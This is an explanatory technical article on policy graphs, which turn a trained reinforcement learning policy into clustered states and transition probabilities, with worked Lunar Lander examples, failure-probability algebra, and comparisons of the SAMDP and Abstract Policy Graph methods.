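# Policy graphs: representing a trained reinforcement learning policy as states and transitions for inspection and vulnerability analysis

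## How a trained policy becomes a graph of states and transitions

A policy graph is a diagram of how a trained reinforcement learning agent behaves. Each node stands for a group of similar situations that the agent met in recorded runs. Each arrow stands for an observed move from one group to another, and the number beside it gives the share of departures from the first group that went to the second. The agent's policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what the agent will do over the next few hundred steps, but a person can follow a graph of twenty or thirty nodes by eye. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) classes such graphs as policy-level explanations, which describe an agent's long-run behaviour rather than single actions. Engineers also use the graphs to look for weaknesses. *Utilizing Explainability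 Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) presents ARLIN, a toolkit from the US research organisation MITRE for finding an agent's weak points before anyone deploys it.

### States, actions, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in an environment, such as a game, a simulator or the physical world. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that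 makes later rewards count for less.

For example, in the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a small simulator that many researchers use as a test case, a craft has to land on a pad. Its state consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the angle, one for the rate of turn, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent can do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine. The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and levels out. Firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points per frame, a crash subtracts 100, and a safe landing adds 100. The run ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

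A policy is the trained rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy draws its action from a set of probabilities. A rollout, or episode, is one recorded run from start to end.

The value of a state s under a policy π is the total future reward, usually discounted, that an observer should expect if the agent starts in s and keeps to π:

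V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The action-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation, except that the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and then follows π. For a deterministic policy, V(s) = Q(s, π(s)). The spread of the Q-values within one state measures how much the next action matters. When a craft is high above the pad, upright and slow, it loses little by drifting for one frame, so its four Q-values are close together. When it is near the ground and tipping over, they can be far apart, because one action may save the landing and another may ruin it. Topin and Veloso (2019) point out in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that many training methods learn an estimate of V or Q alongside the policy, so an analyst can often use these values without learning them separately. However, they are still the network's estimates and may be wrong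 in exactly the states where the agent fails.

### From a fixed policy to a Markov chain

During training the policy keeps changing. Once training stops, the policy settles the action in every state, or at least its probabilities, and the action drops out of the description:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other, where the next state depends only on the current one. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, also keep the rewards and call this a Markov reward process. They studied agents that play Atari video games. These games involve no chance, so a deterministic policy gives every state exactly one successor.

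The chain describes one policy in one environment. Retraining the agent or changing the gravity setting in Lunar Lander produces a different chain. The state must also be complete. The simulator has an optional wind whose force depends on a clock that is not among the eight numbers. With the wind on, the same eight numbers can lead to different next states, so a chain over those numbers is no longer exact.

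Even where the chain is exact, it is far too large to read. Six of the eight lander numbers vary continuously, so a craft almost never passes through the same state twice, and a graph of exact states would be a set of separate paths, one per rollout. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) notes that, in the worst case, an episode of 100 time steps needs 100 nodes. The graph can also be too large when states are discrete. Topin and Veloso tested their method on an invented manufacturing task in which the state records which items the agent holds. With 30 items there are 2³⁰ possible states, or about 1.07 billion. Each additional item doubles the number of states, but the number of nodes in their grouped graphs grew more slowly than the number of items.

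Analysts therefore group exact states into abstract states, each of which becomes a node, and examine how the agent moves between them. This grouping may not preserve the chain property, because two exact states in the same group may have different futures, and how the agent entered the group may affect which one it is in. To treat the graph as a chain, the analyst must make the Markov assumption that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. Topin and Veloso adopt this assumption as a simplification and accept the approximation error. Baram and colleagues state that they do not claim their model is Markovian.

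### The recipe and its choices

Published methods record rollouts, describe each state, group the states, count the transitions, prune the graph, and draw and label it, in roughly that order. At most of these steps, the analyst makes a choice that changes the finished graph.

The analyst runs the trained policy and records the state, action and reward at every step, along with any internal numbers that later steps need, such as value estimates or activations (the numbers inside the policy's neural network while it processes a state). The analyst also decides how long to record, which starting states to use, and whether to include some random actions. Baram and colleagues had the agent act at random 5 per cent of the time. This widens the range of recorded states, but it also adds moves to the graph that the policy would not have made. Topin and Veloso's method can reuse transitions from training,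 after discarding those in which the finished policy would have acted differently.

The analyst next chooses how to describe states so that they can be compared. For the lander, the description could be its eight numbers, the action the policy takes, the value estimate or the activations. Baram and colleagues start from 512 activations per game state and compress them with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items near each other on a flat map. They then describe each state by its two map coordinates and its value estimate. Two states that are similar under one description can be far apart under another, so this choice affects every later step.

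A clustering algorithm or a set of splitting rules then forms the groups, and the analyst chooses how many. Baram and colleagues searched between 15 and 25 groups because they found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simplistic. McCalmon and colleagues arrange the clusters in a tree, so that a reader can move up for a coarser graph or down for a finer one. They suggest a level by minimising a score that adds the error in value, the uncertainty about which action the agent takes in each node, and a penalty for every extra node. The analyst also sets the weight of that penalty.

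Episode endings need their own nodes. Topin and Veloso send every final transition to a single end node. That is enough for their manufacturing task, where an episode can end only when the agent has made the desired item, but analyzing failures requires at least two end nodes, to distinguish failure from success. MITRE's *Explainability Tutorial*, which applies ARLIN to a publicly available Lunar Lander policy, has two nodes for the beginnings of episodes and four for the endings: two for successes, one for a hard landing and one for a flight out of bounds.

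For the counting itself, let n(i, j) be the number of recorded moves from group i to group j. The transition probability is the share of departures from i that lead to j:

p(i, j) = n(i, j) / Σₖ n(i, k)

Some analysts count every time step, including those on which the agent stays in the same cluster. Much of the probability then goes to arrows that loop from a node back to itself. Counting only departures removes these loops, but also removes information about how long the agent stays in each cluster. In a chain, the probability of eventually reaching a given end node is the same with either method. Baram and colleagues also ignore flickers, which are visits to a cluster that last less than a set number of steps, because a state near the border between two clusters can otherwise produce many meaningless transitions.

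Pruning rare arrows keeps the drawing legible; Baram and colleagues remove those with a probability below 0.1. In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) tried two standard layout algorithms but found the graph clearer when they placed each node at the average map position of its states. They labelled each node with the average of its game screens. In the game Breakout, these images showed the ball's position and direction, but they tended to be confused for nodes with many outgoing arrows. A node that is hard to label may therefore group too many different states. McCalmon and colleagues instead label each node with a sentence built from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state that the user supplies in advance.

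The settings in use differ a good deal:

| Work | Recorded data | Description of a state | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baram and colleagues | 120,000 states for each of three Atari games | Map coordinates from activations, value estimate | 15 to 25 |
| Ben Zrihem and colleagues | 120,000 states for each of two Atari games | Map coordinates from activations, value estimate | 20 |
| Topin and Veloso | Transitions from half of the non-terminal states | Action, yes-or-no features, value | As many as the splitting rule yields |
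| McCalmon and colleagues | Fewer than 500 time steps | State features, action, value | The user's choice, with a suggested level |
| MITRE | 50,000 time steps of Lunar Lander | Activations | 26, of which 6 are beginnings or endings |

### A lander over 100 episodes

In an invented example, an analyst records 100 episodes of a lander and sorts the states into five nodes: start, hover (upright and under control), tilt, landed and crashed. Counting the departures from each node gives six arrows.

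| From | To | Count | Departures from the node | Transition probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | hover | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| start | tilt | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| hover | landed | 81 | 90 | 0.90 |
| hover | tilt | 9 | 90 | 0.10 |
| tilt | hover | 10 | 29 | 0.34 |
| tilt | crashed | 19 | 29 | 0.66 |

The transition counts are consistent. Craft enter hover 80 times from start and 10 times from tilt, which matches the 90 departures from hover, and the 81 landings and 19 crashes account for all 100 episodes.

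How likely is a crash from each node? The last row gives only the chance of crashing on the next move, and a craft that recovers from a tilt may tilt again. Let c(x) be the chance that an episode now in node x eventually ends in a crash. It is 1 in crashed and 0 in landed. In any other node it is the average of the chances in the next nodes, weighted by the transition probabilities:

c(hover) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × c(tilt)

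c(tilt) = 10/29 × c(hover) + 19/29 × 1

Substituting the first line into the second gives c(tilt) = 1/29 × c(tilt) + 19/29, so 28/29 × c(tilt) = 19/29 and c(tilt) = 19/28, or about 0.68. The chance of failure from hover is a tenth of that, about 0.068, and from start it is 0.8 × c(hover) + 0.2 × c(tilt) = 0.19. For a graph of any size, the same calculation is one matrix equation, c = (I − T)⁻¹f, where T holds the transition probabilities among the nodes that are not endings and f holds the probability of failing on the next move from each of them. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, attach a failure probability of this kind to each node of their graphs, for an agent placed there.

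The crash probability of 0.19 from start matches the 19 crashes in 100 episodes, but this isn't evidence that the graph is right. Counts from complete rollouts always reproduce the overall failure rate, even when the analyst groups the states badly.

The figures for hover and tilt, however, depend on the Markov assumption. Suppose all nine tilts from hover happened to craft that had already tilted once and recovered, and all nine then crashed. A craft hovering without a previous tilt would never crash, while a recovered one would crash nine times in ten. Alternatively, all nine tilts could have happened to craft that had never tilted before, with every recovered craft landing safely. Both histories produce the counts in the table, so the graph gives a 0.068 chance of a crash from hover in either case. The analyst could split hover into two nodes, one for each past, but the graph would be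 larger, with fewer observations for each arrow. With only 29 departures from tilt, the 0.66 already has a standard error of about 0.09, and the tilt node may also mix slight tilts with unrecoverable ones.

Pruning can distort the graph more than sampling error does. The arrow from hover to tilt has a probability of exactly 0.10, so a rule that removes arrows below 0.1 keeps it. If eight of the 90 moves from hover had led to tilt instead of nine, the probability would have been 0.089 and the rule would have removed the arrow. That arrow is the only route from hover to a crash, so a reader of the pruned graph would think hover was perfectly safe. For a failure analysis, it makes sense to calculate the crash probabilities before pruning.

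A failure region is a set of abstract states from which the agent often or always fails. If "often" means more than half the time, the failure region in the example consists of tilt and crashed. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would also include hover and start.

A critical point is a state or abstract state where the choice of action strongly affects success or failure. Tilt is the obvious candidate, but the counts cannot show whether it is one, because they record only where the agent went, not where another action would have taken it. Tilt is critical if one side engine rights the craft and the other flips it. If the craft can no longer recover, tilt is part of the failure region but is not critical, and the choice that mattered came earlier. Researchers therefore use other measures as well, such as the gap between Q-values or how strongly the policy favours one action.

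A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary or an unusual situation can turn into failure. The obvious candidate on this graph is the transition from hover to tilt, which the agent rarely makes when undisturbed. If gusts raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and changed nothing else, solving the equations again would give a chance of crashing of 0.79 from tilt, 0.40 from hover and 0.475 from start, two and a half times the original rate. Assuming that nothing else changes is a strong assumption, because the agent may recover better or worse from a tilt caused by a gust than from one it drifted into. Only a test with gusts in the simulator would show which.

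### What two states must share

Researchers disagree mainly about what two states must have in common to become one node. The steps after grouping are mostly counting and algebra, which leave little to dispute. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and separates the graph-building methods largely by how they form abstract states. Four ways of grouping states stand out.

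One way to build a policy graph is to group states that produce similar activations in the policy's network. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) did this with 120,000 game states, picking out the clusters by hand on a t-SNE map. Topin and Veloso instead group states in which the agent takes the same action and can expect similar reward afterwards. Other researchers define each node from the outset by features that people can name, such as "the lander is tilted". McCalmon and colleagues cluster on state features, action and value, and use nameable predicates only to label the clusters.

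The fourth answer applies to agents with memory, whose next action depends on past observations as well as the current one. Two moments should share a node when the agent is in the same memory state. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Koul and colleagues compressed such an agent's memory into a small set of discrete codes and extracted a finite state machine, a graph whose nodes are memory states. They add that the codes are hard to interpret. *GraphACM* (2026), a method for measuring how consistently a language model agent acts, merges several rollouts of one task into a graph. It defines each abstract state by the current environment and a summary of what the agent has learned so far.

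## The case for grouping states by the network's own activations

A policy network maps a huge variety of inputs to a few outputs, so it has to treat many different inputs alike. If the states it treats alike also produce similar activations, an analyst can find the agent's own categories by grouping the activations, without labelling anything by hand. A person who labels game states will pick distinctions that matter to people. The agent may use different distinctions, and an analyst looking for its mistakes needs to know what they are.

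Part of the argument is plain algebra. The first agents that researchers studied this way were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q(s, a) for every action and take the action with the highest estimate. The last hidden layer of a DQN produces a list of activations h(s), and each Q-value is a weighted sum of them:

Q(s, a) = wₐ · h(s) + bₐ

For two states s and s′, the Q-values of an action a therefore differ by at most ‖wₐ‖ × ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖. States with nearly equal activations have nearly equal Q-values, so the agent takes the same action in both unless its two best actions are almost tied. However, two states that the agent values and treats identically can have very different activations. Breakout has four actions, so the 512 activations of the last layer can vary in at least 508 independent directions without changing any Q-value. Clustering may then produce two nodes when one would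 be enough.

There is also experimental evidence that training pulls activations into groups. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, trained an expert to play Lunar Lander by reinforcement learning and then trained a second network to copy its actions from images. For each pair of actions they calculated

CDNV = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the images that call for each action, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure the spread around those averages. The mean of this ratio over all pairs approached zero during training, so images that called for the same engine ended up close together. In two robot tasks with continuous actions, pushing and stacking blocks, the features clustered by where the target lay relative to the block and which way the block had to turn. They did not cluster when the researchers defined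 the classes by running a clustering algorithm on the actions themselves. Nobody had given the network labels for the direction of the target.

These networks learned by imitation, but *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) reports a similar effect, under certain constraints, in networks trained with policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. Too much of this clustering would hide important differences between states. If a lander's last layer kept only the chosen action, the graph would have four nodes, and a craft drifting safely with its engines off would share a node with one about to crash with its engines off. A DQN's last layer has to keep more than the action because the network also uses that layer to compute Q-values.

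### Maps read by hand

The DQN's creators published a t-SNE map of its activations in 2015. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor used such maps to work out the strategies of agents playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They coloured the points by value estimate, by time and by features they wrote for each game, such as the ball's position or the oxygen left. Clicking on a point showed the game screen and the pixels that most affected the network's estimate.

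In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball can score from above without danger of falling. Three clusters on the map contained the states where the agent was digging. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed until the tunnel was open, and all paths onward passed through a single point on the map. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent valued these states as highly as states with a finished tunnel. A person listing features for Breakout by hand would probably not have included this bug.

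Seaquest is a better test because nearly identical screens can require opposite decisions. A submarine that surfaces for air with no rescued diver on board loses a life, and only a few pixels show whether it is carrying one. The map separated states with a diver on board from states without one, and the researchers also used it to find weaknesses in the agent. The agent never explored the bottom of the screen or collected more than two divers, and its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available.

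A referee for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, found the results useful but objected that the process was still largely manual. Related states could appear in several clusters, and the borders between clusters were not always obvious. The researchers agreed in their reply that their analysis was manual and specific to each problem. This weakens the claim that the categories are the agent's own, because although the network had arranged the points, people decided where one cluster ended and described it with features they had written.

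### Four models of one policy

Baram, Zahavy and Mannor automated the clustering in the same year. They call the result a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). It combines two older ways of simplifying a Markov decision process (MDP), replacing exact states with clusters and single actions with skills. A skill is a stretch of behaviour with a set of starting states, a rule for acting and a rule for stopping.

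| Model | States | Moves | Difficulty for an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Exact states | Single actions | Far too many states and steps to read |
| Semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) | Exact states | Skills | Still too many states, and the analyst must identify the skills |
| Aggregated MDP (AMDP) | Clusters | Single actions | Still too many steps, and the chain property may be lost |
| SAMDP | Clusters | Skills that lead from one cluster to another | The skills depend on the clusters, and the chain property may be lost |

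A 2017 edition of *Graying the black box*, by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, illustrates the difference with a small maze in which an agent fetches a ball and returns to its starting point. Each state records the agent's coordinates (x, y) and whether it has reached the ball. The routes out and back overlap, so clustering by position puts outbound and homebound states in the same node. To separate them, the researchers replace x with 2L − x once the agent has reached the ball, where L is the width of the maze. If L is 10, a square at x = 3 stays at 3 on the way out and moves to 17 on the way back. Each cluster then belongs to one leg of the trip, and the arrows between clusters show the agent's plan.

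People supplied the transformation for the maze. The researchers argue that the DQN learns an equivalent one for Atari by itself, one that separates states with different futures even when they look alike. The Seaquest states with and without a diver are an example.

### Building a SAMDP

Baram and colleagues first use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce the 512 last-layer activations of each state to 50 numbers. They then use t-SNE to reduce the 50 to two. It converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves the points around a flat map until the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. The researchers told an ICML referee that using PCA first shortens t-SNE's running time. Because t-SNE can stretch or shrink distances, two states can be neighbours on the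 map and still differ in activations, so the bound on Q-values no longer applies there.

In the 2017 edition, the researchers scale the third coordinate, the DQN's value estimate, to the same variance as the two map coordinates, so it counts as much as either in the clustering. Their clusters therefore depend partly on expected reward and are not a test of grouping by activations alone.

The clustering algorithm is a variant of k-means. Ordinary k-means assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It ignores the order of the states, so Baram and colleagues also take account of the w states before and the w states after each one. They assign the state at time t to the cluster i that minimises

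Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − μᵢ‖², summed over j from t − w to t + w

When the squares are expanded, the sum equals (2w + 1)‖x̄ − μᵢ‖² plus a term that is the same for every cluster, where x̄ is the average position of the states in the window. The rule therefore assigns each state by a moving average of the states around it, which stops the label from flipping back and forth near a border. But at w = 7, the largest setting tested, the average covers 15 consecutive states, and a brief event can be absorbed into the surrounding cluster. This is a problem for failure analysis, where the decisive moment may last only a few frames.

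The skills follow directly from the clusters. Whenever the agent leaves cluster i for cluster j, the analyst counts one use of the skill σᵢⱼ. The skill's length k is the average number of steps the agent spends in i before leaving for j, and its reward is the average discounted reward over those steps:

Rᵢⱼ = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ]

Baram and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from the same counts, leaving out flickers and rare arrows. In Breakout, the graph had few arrows per node and recovered much of the tunnel-digging sequence that people had found by hand. They acknowledge that the graph does not describe how the agent acts inside a cluster, and that any artefact of the clustering carries over to the skills.

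### The value of a cluster

With a reward and a length on every arrow, the graph provides its own value estimates, which the analyst can compare with the DQN's. Let rᵢ be the expected reward of the next skill from cluster i, that is, the average of Rᵢⱼ weighted by the transition probabilities p(i, j). If all skills have the same length k, the value of cluster i is this reward plus the discounted value of the cluster where the agent arrives:

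V(i) = rᵢ + γᵏ Σⱼ p(i, j) V(j)

In matrix form this is V = r + γᵏPV. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γᵏP)V = r, and therefore

V = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹ r

Baram and colleagues print the equation with a plus sign in place of the minus, as do the workshop paper by Ben Zrihem and colleagues and the 2017 edition. The plus sign cannot be right, because it would make the value r − γᵏPr + γ²ᵏP²r − …, which subtracts the reward of the second skill, adds that of the third, and so on. Suppose two clusters lead only to each other, every skill earns a reward of 1, and γᵏ is 0.9. The correct value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but the printed formula gives 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The error is probably only in the text, because in the same papers the researchers pick the best skill by maximising Rᵢⱼ + γᵏV(j), which is consistent only with the minus sign, and they found that the graph's values were close to the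 DQN's.

Skills differ in length, so each transition needs its own discount factor. When a skill's length varies between uses, this factor should be the average of the discount factors for the individual uses. Discounting by the average length instead makes later rewards count for too little. For example, if γ = 0.99 and half the uses of a skill last 10 steps and half last 190, the average discount factor is 0.53, but the average length of 100 steps gives 0.37.

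### Choosing among candidate graphs

Changing the number of clusters or the window produces a different graph, so Baram and colleagues score each candidate graph on four criteria. In these criteria, nᵢ is the number of states in cluster i, and the DQN's value for a cluster is the average of its value estimates for the states in that cluster.

| Criterion | Formula | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | ‖V_DQN − V_SAMDP‖ / ‖V_DQN‖ | Low: the graph's values match the DQN's |
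| Inertia | Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖² | Low: states in a cluster lie close together |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ nᵢ Σⱼ p(i, j) log p(i, j) | Low: each cluster has few likely exits |
| Intensity factor | Σⱼ [ p(j, j) / Σᵢ p(j, i) ] | High: the agent tends to stay in a cluster |

A cluster of 5,000 states with a single exit adds nothing to the entropy, while one with two equally likely exits adds 5,000 × ln 2, or about 3,466. Since chance plays little part in these recordings, several likely exits suggest that the cluster mixes states with different futures. The intensity factor requires a count of every time step, so its probabilities differ from those on the arrows between clusters. In the 2017 edition, the researchers invert this ratio and minimise it, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

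The criteria conflict. In Breakout, a small window gave compact clusters but a complicated set of transitions, while a large one kept the agent in each cluster for longer but spread the clusters out. The researchers ranked all 77 combinations of 15 to 25 clusters and window sizes from 1 to 7 on each of the four criteria. They took the top candidate from each list, then the top two, and so on, until one combination appeared in all four selections. This method chooses the graph whose worst rank is best, so a graph that ranks sixth, ninth, fourth and eighth beats one that ranks first three times and twentieth once.

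They then compared the winner with 10,000 graphs built from randomly assigned clusters, and none of these scored better on any criterion. Random clusters are a weak baseline, however. K-means is designed to make inertia small, so a random assignment was very unlikely to do better on that criterion. Consecutive game screens also look alike, so almost any grouping of similar screens will keep the agent in one cluster for longer than a random grouping does. Clusters of raw pixels, or of activations from an untrained network, would probably have beaten the random graphs too. Showing that the trained network's categories add something requires a comparison with other descriptions of the same states.

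### Activations against other descriptions

In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for robot arms. Their method, which is close to that of Baram and colleagues, takes activations from the part of the policy that processes observations, averages them over a sliding window, reduces their dimensionality with UMAP (a technique similar to t-SNE) and clusters them with k-means. A vision-language model then writes a caption for each cluster from sample images. For cases where the Markov assumption may fail, they also offer a tree in which each node stands for the whole sequence of clusters so far. Rollouts with different histories then never share a node, but the tree grows with every new ordering of the clusters.

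The researchers compared how well clusters divided rollouts of three real-world tasks into subtasks. They used the opening and closing of the gripper to mark where each subtask began and ended, and counted a predicted segment as correct only if its overlap with a true segment was at least 75 per cent of the span covered by either or both. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted segments that are correct with the share of true segments found, and have a maximum of 1.

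| Description of a state | No reduction | PCA | UMAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's activations | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.160 | 0.226 |
| Robot's readings of its own body | 0.093 | 0.120 | 0.182 | 0.132 |
| Features from DINOv3, a general image model | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.169 | 0.113 |

On average, the policy's activations did clearly better than the alternatives, including a general image model that had never learned the task. This is the most direct support for the view, although all the scores are low and vary widely between the three tasks. In the UMAP column, the policy's activations came last, yet Bauer and colleagues use UMAP for their other graphs because it gives the most legible results. In this experiment, the activations held useful information about subtasks but lost much of their advantage when compressed into a form that is easy to read. The policies also learned from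 demonstrations, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

### Training the clusters with the policy

*Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2025) instead makes the map and the clusters part of the agent, using a module that builds them during training. In their slides on the paper, Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier Atari work for grouping states manually and for relying on t-SNE maps that change with the random seed. They also note that Atari scenes are fixed, so states with similar meanings tend to have similar pixels anyway. They use Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, so that the same situation can appear against different scenery.

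An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024), describes the architecture. The policy network first turns the game image into a list of features. A small additional network maps these features to a point in two dimensions, and a loss term trains it to keep similar states close together. The module also learns eight codes, one for each cluster, and assigns each state the code that fits it best. The policy then uses this code as an input when choosing an action. All of these components are trained together with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike t-SNE, which arranges a fixed set of points, the trained network can place a new state on the map immediately. Because each state already has a code, an analyst can draw a policy graph with eight nodes by counting the transitions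 between codes.

The researchers used the clusters to explain a fault in the game Ninja, where the agent must cross a series of ledges to touch a mushroom at the end of the level. Sometimes the agent paced back and forth instead of finishing, which they attribute to its having learned to respond to the wall rather than the mushroom. If the two usually appear together in training, an agent can earn its reward by relying on either one. Grouping states by activations can help reveal a cause like this when hand-chosen features would miss it. A person choosing features for Ninja would almost certainly include whether the mushroom is visible but might well leave out the wall, and a graph built on those features would show the pacing but not its cause. However, a cluster shows only which states the network groups together. To confirm the cause, one would edit the wall or the mushroom out of the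 image and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, much as Zhang and colleagues removed the carrot from scenes in another game, Jumper.

The module can change the policy it is meant to explain, because the extra losses alter the features and the code affects the action. In Zhang and colleagues' training curves, agents with the module score about as well as ordinary PPO agents. The curves cover only three random seeds, which is few for a method whose results often vary from seed to seed. They are reasonable evidence that the module reduces performance little, but not that the two agents behave alike, since agents with equal scores may fail in different places. A better check would be to run both agents on the same states and count how often they choose the same action.

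How much the objection matters depends on which agent is deployed. If engineers deploy the agent with the module, the clusters describe the deployed policy, and because the code is one of the policy's inputs, they are more plausibly the agent's own categories than clusters drawn after training. If engineers have to examine a policy that someone else has trained, they would need to train a new agent, and what they learned about its faults might not apply to the original. Tools that work on a finished policy, such as MITRE's ARLIN, avoid this problem by clustering its existing activations.

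Two further results from Zhang and colleagues count against the claim that networks sort states this way without help. They found no clear clusters in a t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent's features. They also found that in Ninja, the rate of transitions between clusters was almost the same for trained and untrained networks. Smooth movement from one cluster to the next may therefore come largely from the similarity of consecutive frames, and an analyst who sees it in a graph should run the same method on an untrained network before attributing it to learning.

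## The case for grouping states by the agent's actions and expected reward

An engineer may want to know when a lander will fire its main engine and whether it will then land safely. Answering these questions doesn't require knowing how the network represents the craft, so on this view two states belong in the same node if the agent acts alike in both and can expect a similar reward afterwards. The analyst needs only the policy's actions and a value for each state, so the approach works equally well for a neural network, a table of actions or a program whose code is secret. Clustering activations can put two states in separate nodes because of differences that never affect what the agent does, and this approach avoids that problem.

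Topin and Veloso start from a stricter ideal. They treat two states s₁ and s₂ as interchangeable if, at every future time step t, the agent is about as likely to take each action after starting from s₁ as after starting from s₂:

P(aₜ = a | s₁) ≈ P(aₜ = a | s₂), for every action a and every t

If the environment is deterministic and the match is exact, each node has exactly one successor and the Markov assumption holds without error. In a stochastic environment, two states can meet the condition and still have different transition probabilities, so the graph can show only the average of those probabilities.

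Checking the condition directly would mean working out all the later actions from every state. Topin and Veloso instead compare the current action and the value V(s), which averages over the future under the policy and usually comes with a trained agent. This takes much less computation but loses information. Suppose one lander is certain to earn 50 points, while another has a 75 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 25 per cent chance of losing 100. Both have a value of 50, although only the second is in danger. The method can also use other functions of the state in place of V, so an analyst looking for failures could use an estimated chance of crashing.

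### Building an Abstract Policy Graph

Topin and Veloso call their graphs Abstract Policy Graphs. Their 2019 algorithm, APG Gen, requires a deterministic policy and a description of each state in binary features, which are either 0 or 1. The policy itself can use other inputs, because the binary features serve only to sort the states. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Discard any transitions from training in which the finished policy would have acted differently.
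2. Sort the remaining transitions into one group per action.
3. Within each group, calculate how important each feature is for the value.
4. Find the largest importance in any group, ignoring its sign. If it exceeds a threshold ε, split that group into the states where the feature is 0 and the states where it is 1, and recalculate the importances in both halves.
5. Repeat step 4 until no importance exceeds ε. Each remaining group is an abstract state.
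6. Count the transitions between groups to get the transition probabilities.

Step 2 gives every node a single action, so a reader can label each node with its action. However, someone has to turn continuous measurements into binary features. For Lunar Lander, this means choosing cut-offs such as "tilted by more than 20 degrees", and the algorithm cannot use distinctions the cut-offs leave out.

The importance measure comes from earlier work by Zien and colleagues on ranking features. For a group c and a feature f, let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of states in which f is 0 and 1, and let q₀ and q₁ be the average values of those states. The importance is

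I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

Apart from its sign, this formula gives the standard deviation of the numbers the analyst gets by replacing each state's value with the average for its half of the group. Their variance is p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁)².

Suppose the agent takes the same action in 400 states. In 300 of them it lacks a certain component, and their average value is −5. In the other 100 it has the component, and their average value is −1. The importance is then

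(−5 − (−1)) × √(0.75 × 0.25) = −4 × 0.433 = −1.73

The magnitude, 1.73, is above the threshold of 1 that Topin and Veloso used, so the algorithm splits the group. The minus sign means states with the component have the higher value.

Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap in Q-value between the best and second-best actions, which they give as 1 for their test task. They reason that if no importance exceeds ε, changing any one feature should change the value by no more than ε on average. This does not follow, because the square root in the formula is never more than 0.5 and shrinks as a feature becomes rarer or more common:

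| Share of states with the feature | √(p₀p₁) | Difference in average value needed to reach an importance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 0.433 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 10.1 |

The weighting makes sense for a compact summary, since a split that affects few states adds a node but explains little of the agent's usual behaviour. It is a drawback for failure analysis. If a fault appears in one state in 10,000 and the lander loses 100 points by crashing, the fault's importance is just under 1, and the faulty states stay in the same node as the normal ones.

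### Node descriptions and running time

If the analyst keeps a list of the splits, each node has an exact description. A recorded state belongs to the node if and only if the policy takes the node's action there and each feature used in the splits has the listed value. In one of Topin and Veloso's examples, a node contains all the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the node's action is to make item 1. Making item 1 requires exactly those two components, so an operator can check the agent's behaviour against the production rules.

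Topin and Veloso also conclude that the agent would treat a state differently if any listed feature changed, and that it ignores all other features. Neither conclusion is guaranteed. The description also includes the agent's action, and changing an unlisted feature may change that action. After further splits, two nodes that differ in a listed feature can also have the same action and nearly the same average value. The description therefore sorts recorded states reliably, but it is only a guide to which features the agent responds to.

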